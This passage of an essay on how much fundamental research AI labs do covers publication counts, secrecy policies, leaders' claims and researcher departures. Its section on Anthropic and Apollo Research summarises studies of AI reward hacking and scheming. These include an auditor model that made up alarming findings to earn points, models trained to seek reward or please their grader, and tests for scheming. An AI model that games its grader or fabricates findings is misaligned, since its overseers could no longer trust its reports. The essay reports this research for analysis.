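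Meta long resembled DeepMind more than OpenAI, with a large group of researchers who published freely and released their models. Its 64 papers in the table are an undercount because the study did not collect papers from Meta's own website. The main Chinese companies had high output but modest influence in the older count by Cottier and colleagues. Huawei ranked fourth and Tencent sixth by number of publications, but they and Baidu had few citations per author. SenseTime, which specialized in computer vision, was an exception, with 37 citations per author.

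Those figures end before DeepSeek became prominent. In its reports, DeepSeek explains a way to reduce the memory a model needs while it answers, and a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute, in enough detail for other companies to adopt both. Most of this is very good applied research. DeepSeek is more open than OpenAI about how to build a model, but that openness doesn't make its work more fundamental.

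### Anthropic and the classification of safety research

Anthropic publishes on a narrower range of subjects than DeepMind and concentrates heavily on interpretability and alignment (making models act as people intend). Whether its papers are mostly fundamental depends on how one classifies safety research.

Safety is a goal, like health in medicine, and work toward it can be any type of research or development. Trying to explain why models deceive people is fundamental research if the explanation should hold for models in general. Inventing a training method that makes them deceive less often is applied research. Running an existing test to see whether next month's product deceives its users is development, or just quality control. Safety researchers do all of these things, sometimes on the same team, so counting all or none of a lab's safety budget as fundamental research is a mistake.

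Two of Anthropic's 2026 publications are clearly applied. In one of them, *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) set out to build a specific tool and had a score to beat. They trained a small model to question other models and uncover hidden bad behavior. In early attempts, the auditor learned to earn points by making up alarming findings. They got better results by having a judge compare two investigations of the same model and by including models with no hidden bad behavior. The auditor then matched a much larger model, scoring 72.7 for audit quality against the larger model's 68.0.

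Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for training methods that would reduce ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. This may greatly speed up safety research. But the agents were asked to raise scores on existing tests, which they could do without anyone understanding why a method worked. The work came out of a fellowship program at Anthropic, so a count of the company's publications might include or exclude it, depending on the affiliations listed.

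The study by Delaney and colleagues shows how much the answer can depend on how papers are classified. They collected safety papers from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind from January 2022 to July 2024. They included a paper if it was on a company's website or if its first author listed the company as an affiliation. The last column shows the result of applying the working rule to their categories.

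| Category | Papers | Likely type |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | Applied, some borderline |
| Interpretability | 19 | Mostly fundamental |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 | Mostly applied |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Applied or development |
| Power-seeking by models | 3 | Either |
| Honesty | 3 | Either |
| Safety by design | 2 | Either |
| Making models forget dangerous skills | 2 | Applied |
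| Deliberately flawed models for study | 1 | Either |

If only the interpretability papers count as fundamental research, the share is 24 percent. Adding every paper on human feedback and every paper classed as "either" raises it to 74 percent. The true figure is probably nearer the low end, because most research on human feedback tries to make a training method work better. The study covers only safety papers, and an earlier version missed some relevant ones because of faulty code. Two of its categories, safety among groups of AI systems and control of untrusted systems, had no papers. Researchers have since done a good deal of work on control, so the mix has changed.

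Safety research also overlaps with work on making models more capable. Delaney and colleagues give the example of human feedback, which began as a safety technique and turned out to make chatbots more helpful. They say there is no clear boundary between the two kinds of work. A lab can therefore truthfully describe the same project as "safety" to the public and "product quality" to its managers. Neither label determines whether the project is fundamental research, so that question is best settled separately.

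Safety made up 16 percent of corporate generative AI papers in the data from Strauss and colleagues, compared with 12 percent at universities. Even if all the safety papers were fundamental, they would be too small a share to show whether companies as a whole mainly do fundamental research.

### A case from December 2026

A recent paper on reinforcement learning from Apollo Research shows how much depends on the choice of test. Apollo began by testing AI models for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate. In *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), it announced that such tests had become its second priority. It said that testing today's models could not show what the next generation would do, so it would study how training produces scheming. By the working rule, Apollo was moving from product testing toward fundamental research on the same subject.

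Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, by Teun van der Weij and six co-authors, appeared on December 3, 2026. It presents a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make some traits more common in a model during reinforcement learning.

A toy calculation, not the paper's own, shows how selection works. Suppose a model shows some trait in 10 percent of its attempts at a task. Attempts with the trait succeed 60 percent of the time, and the rest succeed 40 percent of the time. Engineers then train the model to imitate only the successes. Out of 100 attempts, 6 successes have the trait and 36 do not, so the trait's share rises to 6 in 42, or about 14 percent. After another round it is 20 percent. The trait spreads because it is correlated with success, even though nobody asked for it and it may be undesirable.

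The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same total compute, favors strategies that work on every kind of task, such as seeking reward for its own sake. If a lab divides 100,000 attempts evenly among 10 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind has 10,000 chances to be rewarded. With 1,000 kinds of task, it has 100. A habit of working out what the grader rewards can succeed in all 100,000 attempts in both cases.

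Four of the paper's seven authors work at Apollo, one at OpenAI, one at Anthropic and one at the nonprofit Redwood Research. The labs would get very different amounts of credit for the paper depending on which of the above studies' rules was used.

| Counting rule | Apollo | OpenAI | Anthropic | Redwood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full credit to every author's employer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Credit divided among authors | 4/7 | 1/7 | 1/7 | 1/7 |
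| First author's employer only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Crediting OpenAI and Anthropic with a seventh of the work each is about right for accounting purposes, although it can't show who had the ideas. Giving either lab full credit would be too generous because, according to the page, the research agenda belongs to the Apollo authors and does not necessarily reflect the views of the others or their institutions. Giving the labs no credit seems too harsh, since their staff helped do the work.

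The paper is fundamental by the test of generality, because its framework covers a whole family of training methods and was checked on several training setups and models. Its aim is harder to classify. The paper tries to explain why traits spread, but it also says that finding the causes is crucial for designing better interventions, and a strict reader of the OECD's definition could consider that applied. Time to payoff also points toward applied research, because a lab could use the results to choose the tasks for its next training run.

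The work's novelty is harder to judge. *Physics of RL*, an earlier post with a toy model, had proposed that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely and had called for a "physics of RL dynamics," so a specialist could have guessed the direction of the result. Van der Weij and colleagues added a general way to measure the effect and tests on real models, and nobody could have derived either from the toy model.

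A lab's commercial motives also don't determine whether its research is fundamental. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, with a separate product team to build monitoring for AI agents. It said it expected safety to become a large market. Better knowledge of how bad traits arise could help it sell its monitoring products, much as Bell Labs had commercial reasons to study semiconductors.

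Outsiders have already begun to test whether related findings hold for other models. In July 2026, Apollo and OpenAI reported that versions of OpenAI's o3 model from later in reinforcement learning sided more with what they believed their grader wanted. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the experiment on Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after such training, and did not find the effect. Olmo was trained differently from o3, so this doesn't refute the original result, but it is a reason not to assume it holds for every model.

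By the working rule, the December paper is fundamental research with a use in view, because its main result is an explanation that should apply beyond any one model. If the framework fits only the models the authors tested, the paper will still have been an attempt at fundamental research, though not a very successful one.

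## What the labs keep unpublished

The labs choose which of their work to publish, so their papers are not a random sample of their research. A lab will look more scientific than it is if it publishes its science and keeps quiet about its product work, and less scientific if it keeps its best ideas secret. The labs' publication rules, as far as outsiders know them, suggest that both distortions occur, but for different kinds of work.

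### Google DeepMind's embargo

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). According to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), "strategic" papers about generative AI now had to wait six months, and researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. One current researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind stopped some papers altogether.

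DeepMind replied that it had always been committed to advancing AI research and that the new rules preserved its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the company told the newspaper that DeepMind still published hundreds of papers a year. Both accounts could be true, since a lab can publish that many and still hold back the few papers its competitors most want.

Delaying a paper does less damage to the public record than banning it. Under a six-month embargo, the transformer paper would have come out in December 2017 instead of June, and OpenAI might have finished its first GPT model a few months later. An embargo also has little lasting effect on how many papers a lab publishes each year, because after the first six months, papers are released about as fast as new ones are held back. A ban keeps work out of the record permanently, and outsiders don't know how many papers DeepMind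 has banned.

According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said DeepMind also held back some work because it showed Google's models performing worse than others or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Most comparisons of that kind are product testing or applied research, so withholding them would make DeepMind's research look slightly more fundamental than it is.

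The embargo was aimed at generative AI, and DeepMind has gone on publishing biology. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, was therefore probably too pessimistic when she told The Next Web that it was hard to imagine DeepMind releasing something like AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. But commercial pressure affects science too. When DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, it left out the code, and academics had to wait six months for it.

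In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, confirmed the general trend. He told Reed Albergotti of the news site Semafor that commercial pressure prevented companies from sharing some research as openly as before, which he called "a shame on the one hand, but it's understandable." *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that he thought the pullback was one of the things slowing AI down. His remark is better evidence than the anonymous complaints because he had little reason to exaggerate his own lab's secrecy.

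### OpenAI since GPT-4

OpenAI's founders promised in 2015 to encourage researchers to publish and to share any patents with the world. In its 2018 charter, the company said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. Its 2020 paper on GPT-3 still gave the number of parameters, the shape of the network and the mix of training text.

In March 2023, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) broke with earlier practice. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4 was a transformer trained on public and licensed data and then on human feedback. Citing competition and safety, it withheld the model's size and the rest of its architecture, the hardware, the amount of compute, the training method and how it built the dataset. Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave no more detail in person, answering "We just teach it not to hallucinate" when someone asked how the company had made GPT-4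 less likely to invent facts (Fortune, 2023).

Most of what OpenAI withheld about GPT-4 would not count as fundamental research. The number of parameters, for example, is a fact about one product and would have helped a competitor more than a theorist. But the architecture and training method, also withheld, may have included new ideas of general use. OpenAI did publish one fairly general result. Its researchers had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the compute, and had predicted most of its scores on a programming test before training finished.

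OpenAI's recent output follows a similar pattern. The company is fairly open about what its models discover but much less open about how it built those models. Between October 26 and November 6, 2026, its *Research* page gained six entries: two benchmarks, a system that found and fixed 948 flaws in the Linux operating system, an account of how OpenAI monitors its models for misbehavior, a piece on engineering with ChatGPT, and a set of scientific results. None was about how to build a better model. OpenAI did try to make the scientific results useful to outsiders. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the manuscripts "raw research data" and says that the company asked outside experts to organize groups to make sense of them.

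OpenAI may also be selective about publishing unfavorable research. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* summarizes a WIRED report that the company had become "more guarded" about its economists' negative findings, such as data on jobs that AI might replace. WIRED relied on four anonymous sources, and OpenAI said it had only expanded the team's scope. Saunders, in *AI Politics 13*, compares the alleged practice with drug companies' former habit of not publishing failed trials. The comparison is fair if the allegation is true, but a study of the job market does not show whether OpenAI does fundamental AI research.

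### Anthropic's reasons for silence

In *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023), Anthropic said it generally did not publish its capabilities research, to avoid speeding up progress in AI capabilities. This research makes models better at tasks in general, for example through more efficient language models or better reinforcement learning. Anthropic's two other categories were "alignment capabilities" research, which develops ways to train models to be more helpful, honest and harmless, and "alignment science", which tries to find out whether those methods work and what is going on inside the models.

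At the time there was some reason to take this at face value. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, and presumably lost customers by doing so. A forum post, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, complains that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would not push the frontier of capabilities, and that it later released models which did. Anthropic could still hold to its rule on papers while competing hard on products, because it can sell a model without publishing the methods behind it. But a company with some of the strongest models on the market also has an obvious commercial reason to keep its methods secret, and outsiders can't tell from its silence which reason matters more.

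Withholding research affects paper counts in the same way whatever the motive. Anthropic's publications come mostly from two of its three types of research, and the third contributes most directly to the next model. Its papers concentrate heavily on interpretability and alignment partly because of this publication rule, and that concentration shows little about how the company divides its effort.

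### Whether the Chinese labs are still open

DeepSeek's reports on its methods were the best-known exception to this secrecy in 2025. Moonshot AI, another Chinese start-up, also explained that year how it had kept the training of a very large model stable. Chinese companies still release their models. Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads over the past year from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. In November 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) calls the largest open model in the world. Both outlets are state media with an interest in celebrating Chinese AI.

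As People's Daily Online explains, "open source" in AI mostly means that a company releases a model's weights, its finished parameters. Anyone can then run the model, see its size and design, and study its insides, which helps outsiders do fundamental research of their own. But the weights don't show how the company chose its data, designed its reinforcement learning tasks or decided what to try. The Chinese labs have clearly continued to release weights, although Alibaba has kept those of some of its best models private, including Qwen3-Max in 2025. It is less certain that the labs are as open about their methods as DeepSeek was with R1.

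Openness also suits a lab that is behind, because giving its work away can win it users and outside help. A leading lab that did the same would mostly help its rivals. If a Chinese lab took the lead and then stopped publishing, that would be evidence about its market position, not about how much research it did.

### Measures of secrecy

Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the best-known attempt to measure openness. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Anthropic scored 46 and Google 41, while OpenAI fell from 49 to 35. IBM scored highest, with 95.

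The fall is partly an artifact of measurement. The researchers changed the questions and raised the standard for several of them. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also states that only 30 percent of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 percent. Companies that prepare their own reports tend to score higher, so some of the lost points may reflect unwillingness to fill in a long form.

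The index also covers much more than research. Only three of the 100 questions are about training methods and code, while 36 are about how people use the model and what rules apply to them. DeepSeek, which showed other companies how to train a reasoning model, scored 32, below OpenAI. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a lab hides its ideas. Some individual results are more useful. Google and OpenAI scored zero in the category that covers a model's size, architecture and origins. One question is about how a company divides its compute among its teams, and a good answer would do more to settle how much research the labs do than the rest of the index combined.

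Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that 80 of 95 notable models released in 2025 came without their training code, and only 4 came with open-source training code. In 2020 the two groups were about equal in size. The labs with the most powerful models have also stopped reporting parameters, dataset sizes and training times.

Outsiders can still estimate how much compute went into a model from its hardware or performance, but they have no similar way to estimate how many new ideas went into it. Secrecy therefore hides research better than it hides scaling, which may partly explain the impression that the labs mainly scale.

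### How far the bias can go

Suppose a lab runs 100 projects, of which 30 are fundamental research, and publishes 80 percent of the fundamental projects and 20 percent of the rest. That makes 24 fundamental papers and 14 others, so 63 percent of its papers are fundamental, about twice the share of its projects that are.

Now suppose the lab does the same research but holds back fundamental work, such as a new architecture, because that work matters most. If the two publication rates are reversed, the lab publishes 6 fundamental papers and 56 others, so only about 10 percent of its published papers are fundamental.

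The general relation is simplest in terms of odds:

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{s}{1-s}\times\frac{p_F}{p_O}$$

$s$ is the true share of fundamental projects, $q$ is their share among the papers, and $p_F$ and $p_O$ are the fractions of fundamental and other projects that the lab publishes. Only the ratio of the two rates matters. A lab that published 8 percent of its fundamental work and 2 percent of the rest would appear to do the same share of fundamental research as the first lab above, while publishing a tenth as many papers.

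The formula can also estimate the true share of fundamental projects from the published share. On the strict count in the previous section, 24 percent of the labs' safety papers were fundamental. The true share would be about 7 percent if fundamental safety projects were four times as likely to be published as other safety projects, and about 56 percent if they were a quarter as likely. A ratio of four is probably too large for safety research, which the labs publish fairly freely, but nobody outside the labs knows the real ratio.

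In practice the labs publish some kinds of fundamental research more readily than others. Suppose half of the 30 fundamental projects are attempts to explain how existing models behave, and the lab publishes 80 percent of those. The other half could lead directly to better models, and the lab publishes 20 percent of them, the same rate as for everything else.

| Publication rule | Fundamental papers | Other papers | Fundamental share of papers |
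|---|---|---|---|
| Favors all fundamental work | 24 | 14 | 63% |
| Holds back all fundamental work | 6 | 56 | 10% |
| Favors explanation, holds back better methods | 15 | 14 | 52% |

The last row is closest to what DeepMind and Anthropic have described. The papers still overstate the share of fundamental research, because most product work would be of too little interest to publish even if none of it were secret. But 12 of the 15 fundamental papers explain existing models, although only half of the fundamental projects did. A reader would overestimate how much of the lab's work was fundamental research and underestimate how much of that research was about building better models.

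The labs' papers probably overrepresent their work on interpretability, safety theory and other sciences, and underrepresent new architectures, training methods, ideas about why models generalize badly, and results that embarrass the company. The labs have also tightened their publication rules over time, so a fall in published work on capabilities since 2020 is poor evidence that they do less of it.

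### What outsiders can recover

Some unpublished work still spreads between labs when people change jobs. According to Fortune (2026), 60 percent of the researchers and advanced engineers who had left DeepMind in the previous year went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. Staff at the top labs told Albergotti that people move so fast that the research might as well be published. That may be nearly true for the labs, though Hassabis evidently disagrees. It doesn't help outsiders, because ideas that spread this way but stay unpublished are still missing from every count.

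Public leaks mostly concern products. In 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis published what it said were details of GPT-4, including a size of about 1.8 trillion parameters. OpenAI never confirmed them, and even if they were right, they would reveal little about its fundamental research.

Patents disclose some of the labs' methods. A patent has to explain an invention well enough for a specialist to reproduce it, and most applications become public 18 months after filing. Google, for example, patented the transformer. But a company can seldom prove that a competitor has copied a training method, since the copying happens on the competitor's own computers, so it often has more to gain from keeping the method secret.

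Some of what labs keep unpublished comes out later through rivals' work or the lab's own disclosure, as happened with reasoning models. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote in September 2026 that an internal project called RLSlow had produced the first convincing results in mid-2023. The public saw o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek published its own method in January 2025. Outsiders therefore had a working recipe about a year and a half after OpenAI's first results, and more than a year and a half before Pachocki's account. However, DeepSeek already knew from o1 that the approach worked, and its recipe may differ from OpenAI's.

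Outside assessors could learn more about unpublished work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organizations, including Apollo Research and the evaluator METR, would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company, under rules that cover what they may publish and when. Their task is to check safety, but an assessor with similar access could sort a random sample of a lab's projects by type and publish only the totals.

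Failed projects are the hardest unpublished work to learn about. They leave no result for rivals to rediscover, companies don't patent ideas that didn't work, and labs have little reason to describe them years later. Fundamental research fails more often than product work, so even a good estimate based on leaks, patents and rivals' papers would probably understate how much of it labs do.

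## What insiders say and where researchers go

People who have worked at the labs know about unpublished and failed projects that outsiders don't see. Several have described in interviews how exploratory the work is, but almost all stand to gain from the answer they give. Lab leaders are recruiting scientists and raising money. People who leave often have a grievance or a new company to promote. Those who stay owe their employer confidentiality, so they mostly speak to journalists anonymously or not at all.

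### What the leaders claim

The best-known figure comes from Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind. In December 2025, he told the mathematician Hannah Fry on the lab's podcast that "50% of our effort is on scaling, 50% of it is on innovation." He offered this as a rough way to think about the lab, not an accounting figure. Fry had asked why scaling had not hit a wall, and he was arguing that DeepMind would have an advantage if progress came to depend on new ideas.

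Hassabis didn't say whether "effort" meant people, compute, money or managers' attention. "Innovation" is also vague. A month later he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, in *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, that scaling up current methods "also involves innovation," and spoke separately of "blue sky ideas" for new architectures. So the scaling half may include some innovation, and the other half presumably includes a good deal of applied research.

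In a hypothetical lab with 1,000 researchers, 500 work on innovation. Of those, 200 apply AI to biology and weather, 200 improve known training methods, and 100 look for new architectures or theories. Only the last group, 10 percent of the lab's researchers, does fundamental work on AI, but the lab's leader could still honestly say that half the researchers work on innovation.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in a December 1, 2025 interview on the Core Memory podcast, *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next*, that OpenAI is at its core "a pure AI research company." He said it was always looking for the next paradigm, a new basic way of building models, and that this exploration used more compute than training the finished model.

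Most of that is easy to believe, because Epoch AI had estimated that final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research-and-development compute in 2024. But if final runs cost $500 million out of $5 billion, Chen's comparison would hold with just $600 million of exploration. The remaining $3.9 billion could have gone to routine tests, rehearsals and models awaiting release. If the 2024 proportions still applied, his statement suggests that exploration took at least roughly a tenth of the compute, and some of that exploration is applied research.

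Chen also said that every month or two, he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, rank about 300 projects to decide who gets compute. The research organization had about 500 people, in a company of thousands. That averages fewer than two people per project, and the largest models need big teams, so many projects must be very small or share staff.

Bell Labs also had about 500 research staff when Nelson studied it, but a separate organization there did the development, while OpenAI's 500 include people who build the models it sells. Chen thinks ranking researchers above engineers would be a mistake, because so much of building a large model is making the software a few percent faster and getting the arithmetic to work. He is probably right about how to run an AI lab, but because the 500 include people doing this work, they can't all be counted as doing fundamental research.

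Anthropic's leaders don't seem to have offered a comparable split. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that Anthropic makes only coding and language models and is very good at them. His description, which comes from a rival, leaves out Anthropic's interpretability research but fits the company's narrow range of products.

### Karpathy, Sutton and Chollet

The skeptic in *If an AI financial bubble popped, how much would that change* relied on three well-known researchers. One was Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who left in 2017, spent five years at Tesla and returned in February 2023. As the skeptic remembered it, Karpathy wanted to do fundamental research after he returned, but OpenAI wanted him to work on products, and this was a reason he left a year later.

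Karpathy's public statements at the time don't support this. Maginative's *Andrej Karpathy Leaves OpenAI to Pursue Personal Projects* reports that he wrote that nothing had "happened" and that his year there had been "really great." People often say such things when they leave, so the statement doesn't rule out disappointment. There is also some evidence that his work was close to a product, since The Verge's *AI expert Andrej Karpathy confirms he's left OpenAI* cites a report by The Information that he had been working on an AI assistant. The skeptic's story could be true, but it is weak evidence because it is a recollection of an interview.

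Karpathy has spoken more openly about his first period at OpenAI. He told Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that he had worked on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The agent earned rewards too rarely to learn anything, because it lacked general knowledge. Companies now train similar agents on top of language models, which supply that knowledge. Karpathy thought the project came so early that OpenAI shouldn't have been working on it. OpenAI evidently gave its researchers room to explore in those years, and some of what they tried went nowhere.

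Karpathy's later career makes it harder to cite him as a witness against the labs. In May 2026 he joined Anthropic's pretraining team, and Fortune (2026) reports that he was eager to get back to research. According to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026), he was to help start a group that uses Claude to speed up pretraining research. Most of that sounds like applied research by the working rule, but he clearly doesn't think research has stopped at AI labs.

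The skeptic also cited Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, recalling that he said "something along the lines of" nobody wanting to fund basic research. The skeptic added that Sutton could get money because he is famous. A paraphrase from memory is weak evidence about funding. Sutton's opinion of language models is better documented. Fortune reported in October 2025 that he had called them a "dead end." Someone who believes that will naturally think most AI money is going to the wrong research, even if much of the work on language models is fundamental.

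François Chollet, who created the deep learning software Keras, made the third complaint on the record. In June 2024 he told Patel that language models had "sucked the oxygen out of the room" and that everyone was working on variations of the same thing. He blamed OpenAI for starting the rush and for ending the open publication of leading research, and guessed that the company had set back progress toward AGI by five to ten years. He said progress was faster around 2015, when perhaps a thousandth as many people worked in AI, because they explored more directions.

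Chollet was then working at Google, OpenAI's rival, and was launching a prize for solving ARC, his test of abstract puzzles that most people find easy. He had designed ARC to require new ideas, and believed that existing methods had plateaued. Six months later, OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5 percent on the test using a great deal of compute, compared with 5 percent for GPT-4o. Chollet called this a "surprising and important" step, in a statement reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog.

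The o3 result undermines Chollet's estimate of how far OpenAI had set back the field. It doesn't refute his complaint about variety, because o3 was still a language model, and studies of AI papers had found topics narrowing somewhat before the chatbot boom. But it suggests that a lab can make a large advance without leaving the popular approach. Chollet later left Google to found his own AI company, according to *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, so he now also has a commercial interest in other approaches.

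### Leaving for riskier research

Jerry Tworek is a stronger witness than any of the skeptic's three because he had recently done the work in question. He spent nearly seven years at OpenAI, was in the core group behind o1 and o3, and most recently ran the team that built reasoning models. When he left in January 2026, he told colleagues he wanted to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*.

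Tworek gave his reasons on the Core Memory podcast, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled* summarizes them. He said a company in a close race has to keep showing strong results to hold on to its users and justify the cost of its chips. He also said that assigning each team a fixed area makes research across teams difficult, and that pay is so high that researchers fear losing their jobs and choose projects likely to succeed soon. He wanted to work on entirely new architectures and on continual learning, the ability of a model to keep learning after its release.

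Chen had cited the reasoning program as his main example of OpenAI's willingness to make unpopular bets. He said that when it began, more than two years earlier, pretraining and post-training were both working well and people asked why the company should invest in anything else. Tworek helped make that bet, but a month after Chen's remarks he was leaving because he thought risky work had become too hard to do at OpenAI. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI was bold in 2023 and more cautious by 2026, or if it still makes a few large bets but not the ones Tworek preferred. Every lab turns down good researchers' ideas, and Chen admitted that the hardest part of his job was telling people their project would get no compute.

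Tworek praised Anthropic's focus and expected AGI by about 2029, so he was not hostile to the labs in general. But he had a reason to stress what OpenAI couldn't offer, because he was explaining his departure in public while considering what to do next.

Ilya Sutskever, who has a larger stake in the same argument, said in his November 2025 interview with Patel that 2012 to 2020 was roughly an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He thought the field was now returning to research, "just with big computers." Training text is finite, and he doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do. He also said scaling had made companies so alike that there were now more companies than ideas.

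Sutskever's claim is mostly a judgment about where future gains will come from. His knowledge of what rival labs were doing was somewhat out of date, because he had left OpenAI in 2024. His dates are also too neat, since OpenAI worked on reasoning in the middle of his age of scaling, and he himself offered o1 as an example of an idea that didn't need the most compute.

Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion and sells nothing. Patel pointed out that OpenAI reportedly spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever didn't dispute the figure, but replied that large labs divide their research compute among many kinds of model and lines of work, and that their research staff spend much of their time on product features. If OpenAI divided $5 billion evenly among 20 lines of work, each would get $250 million a year. A company that spread $3 billion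 over three years could put $1 billion a year into one or two ideas. The figure of 20 is invented, and OpenAI ranks its projects to avoid an even division, but the example shows how a much smaller company could outspend OpenAI on a single risky idea.

Other researchers have left large companies to pursue their own approaches. Yann LeCun, who founded Meta's research group, left at the end of 2025. He has long argued that language models can't lead to human-level intelligence, and his new company works on systems that learn how the physical world behaves. David Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, left to start Ineffable Intelligence. It raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round, according to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's long-time chief scientist, left with three other senior researchers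 to found Discovery Loop.

Silver's company and Safe Superintelligence have raised $4.1 billion between them, less than OpenAI spent on research-and-development compute in 2024. Still, the amount makes the skeptic look too pessimistic in doubting that fundamental AI research had become easier to fund, at least for famous scientists. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that very large first rounds for companies with neither products nor research looked "a bit unsustainable." He was competing with such companies for staff, but the worry is reasonable. A company with no product may be doing fundamental research or may just not have built its product yet.

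These companies may not stay as they are. In July 2024 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan observed that OpenAI and Anthropic were changing from research labs into "something resembling regular product companies." OpenAI had cared so little about products that it took six months to release an iPhone app for ChatGPT. Sutskever told Patel that his own company might release products earlier than planned if superintelligence took too long, or because the public would benefit from seeing powerful AI at work.

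### Reorganizations at Google and Meta

In 2023, after the success of ChatGPT, Google carried out its largest reorganization, merging Google Brain with DeepMind under Hassabis, partly to pool the compute that training Gemini required. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead* that Hassabis compared the merged group to a nuclear power plant connected to the rest of the company. The two groups could follow separate research programs before the merger, but afterward they shared a main product.

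A former DeepMind engineer told Nolan that people who had joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google." DeepMind's tighter publication rules also caused friction. The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that DeepMind had reassigned most of the original AlphaFold team within the past year. Some moved to Gemini, but others moved to scientific work on enzyme design, genomics or nuclear fusion, or to Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company.

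In August 2026, Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over daily operations and now reports directly to Google's chief executive. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, reports that the lab had repeatedly missed release dates for Gemini 3.5 Pro and that its engineers complained of 60-hour weeks. Three engineers feared that DeepMind was losing its independence. A Google spokesperson denied that power was moving from London to California and said DeepMind would keep its research autonomy.

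Some DeepMind researchers thought the lab had become too commercial, while three engineers blamed the delays on its failure to prioritize coding, which had become one of the most valuable uses of AI. The engineers' complaint is that DeepMind chose the wrong product work, or did too little of it. Nolan's two articles each rely on only a handful of anonymous current and former staff, some of whom may be sources for both, so they show that the discontent exists but not how common it is.

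Meta has made a similar shift. Its research group, FAIR, had published freely for a decade. In 2025 Meta moved FAIR into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, whose main task was to build competitive models. That October, Meta cut about 600 jobs across the division, including some at FAIR. LeCun left soon afterward. The reorganization is better evidence of Meta's priorities than any leader's description of them, because it led Meta to lose people it had spent years recruiting, but it doesn't show how much long-term research survived.

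### What the staff data show

Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks technical talent, has the most systematic figures on who is moving. According to Nolan, the firm used public information compiled in August 2026 to follow 20,900 people at 10 companies. It counted research scientists, research engineers, machine learning engineers, applied scientists and members of technical staff, but left out managers, interns and people who deal with customers. It may have missed people with little public information about their jobs.

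| Company | Period | People hired for each one who left |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Second quarter of 2023 | About 12 |
| Google DeepMind | Third quarter of 2026 | About 2 |
| Meta | 2025 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 2025 | 5.7 |
| Anthropic | 2025 | 22 |

The ratio depends on hiring as much as on departures, so DeepMind's sharp fall doesn't necessarily mean that its staff have become keener to leave. If a lab that loses 20 people every quarter cuts its quarterly hiring from 240 people to 40, its ratio drops from 12 to 2 even though departures haven't changed. Fast-growing young companies, such as Anthropic, will have high ratios for the same reason. Zeki estimates that Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152 percent a year, compared with 97 percent at OpenAI and 27 percent at DeepMind.

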